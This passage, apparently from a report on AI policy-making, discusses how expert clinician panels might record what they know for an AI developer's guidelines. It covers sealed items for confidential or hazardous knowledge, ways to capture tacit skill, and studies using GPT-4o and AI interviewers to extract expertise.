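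The extra work for the experts looks manageable. If the four clinicians each spend 30 minutes writing, three minutes on each single-source item and one minute on each shared item, each would need 96 minutes. That is slightly longer than one of OpenAI's workshops, and it doesn't include time for testing. A panel of nine with the same number of single-source items per person would need about two hours for those items alone, so larger panels might have to split up by subject.

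Members who write separately could also miss ideas they would have prompted in each other. One clinician in the workshops that Feng and colleagues observed said it helped to have "other voices in the back of your head". The procedure keeps the conversation, and the facilitator can add five minutes of private writing afterwards to catch new ideas. The clerk should log these separately, because they can't count towards the survival rate of what people knew beforehand. The experiment could compare how many valid new ideas each kind of panel produces. If ordinary panels produced many more, that would be a drawback of tracking.

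### Secret and hazardous knowledge

Some knowledge shouldn't go on a shared list. A clinician can't describe a patient whom colleagues might recognise, and an expert may owe an employer confidentiality. Other facts are dangerous to spread. A specialist in eating disorders may know how patients hide weight loss from their doctors, and a published rule that described these methods would teach them to more people.

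A possible solution, again based on inference, is a sealed item. The specialist explains the trick to one authorised person at the developer. The clerk logs only a number, the field and the fact that the item is sealed. The panel discusses a general rule, such as not helping users to deceive their doctors, while the developer keeps the details in unpublished guidelines or tests. Since the panel can't check a sealed item, a second specialist bound by the same confidentiality should check it. An expert who can't tell even the developer should leave the item out, and the survival rate won't include it.

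Experts may also withhold information because it gives them an advantage, as the rivals did in Toma and Butera's experiments. Sealing won't fix that and could even give them an excuse, so the developer should ask for the type of reason each time, such as patient confidentiality or risk of misuse.

### Skills that experts can't put into words

The OCD specialist's ability to recognise a ritual may never appear on her list because she can't describe it. Researchers have long tried to capture such skills, and *Expert Mind* (2026) describes two methods. One is to ask experts to think aloud while they solve a problem, and the other is to hold structured interviews based on cognitive task analysis, a method used in aviation and nuclear energy. The specialist could read a conversation one message at a time and say when she begins to suspect a ritual. An interviewer could then ask what a newly qualified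 therapist would have missed.

Inferring experts' skill from what they do may work better than asking them to explain it. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026), Cho, Funk and colleagues gave GPT-4o 320 maths tutoring conversations. Each ended in a child's mistake and came with a novice's reply and an expert's reply. GPT-4o wrote down the steps the experts seemed to follow. The researchers compared these steps with a guide that earlier researchers had developed by interviewing four expert tutors.

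People with no experience of teaching maths then wrote their own replies. On a scale of 0 to 10, those without a guide scored 0.84 points below the experts. Those with the interview-based guide scored 0.43 below, and those with GPT-4o's guide were level with the experts. Without the example conversations, GPT-4o's guide was no better than the interview-based one.

A language model scored the replies. Among novices, GPT-4o's guide, which told tutors to acknowledge the child's effort and end with encouragement, had a clear advantage only in how caring the replies were. The OCD specialist's skill lies partly in withholding comfort, so a scorer that rewards warmth would mark her down. Other OCD specialists should do the scoring. The method also needs many examples. Cho and colleagues name sufficient exposure to experts' behaviour as a condition for success, and 320 replies at three minutes each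 would take the specialist 16 hours.

An AI interviewer could do some of this work at a time that suits the expert. *SparkMe* (2026) describes one that covers a set list of topics but also follows up on subjects the interviewee raises, which is essential when the developer doesn't know to ask about reassurance. *From Chat to Interview* (2026) builds structured interviewing experience into the model's choice of questions. The design in *Evidence-Traceable Dynamic Interviewer Architecture for Expertise-Adaptive Qualitative Interviews Using Local LLMs* (2026) may suit sealed items, because the model runs locally and the answers can stay under the developer's control.

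None of these interviewers was built for policy panels, and their summaries need checking. In *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026), participants spoke to an AI interviewer with no researcher present and then asked it for a summary to submit. Some summaries were incomplete or unusable. The clerk should keep the full transcript, and the specialist should correct the items drawn from it before the clerk numbers them.
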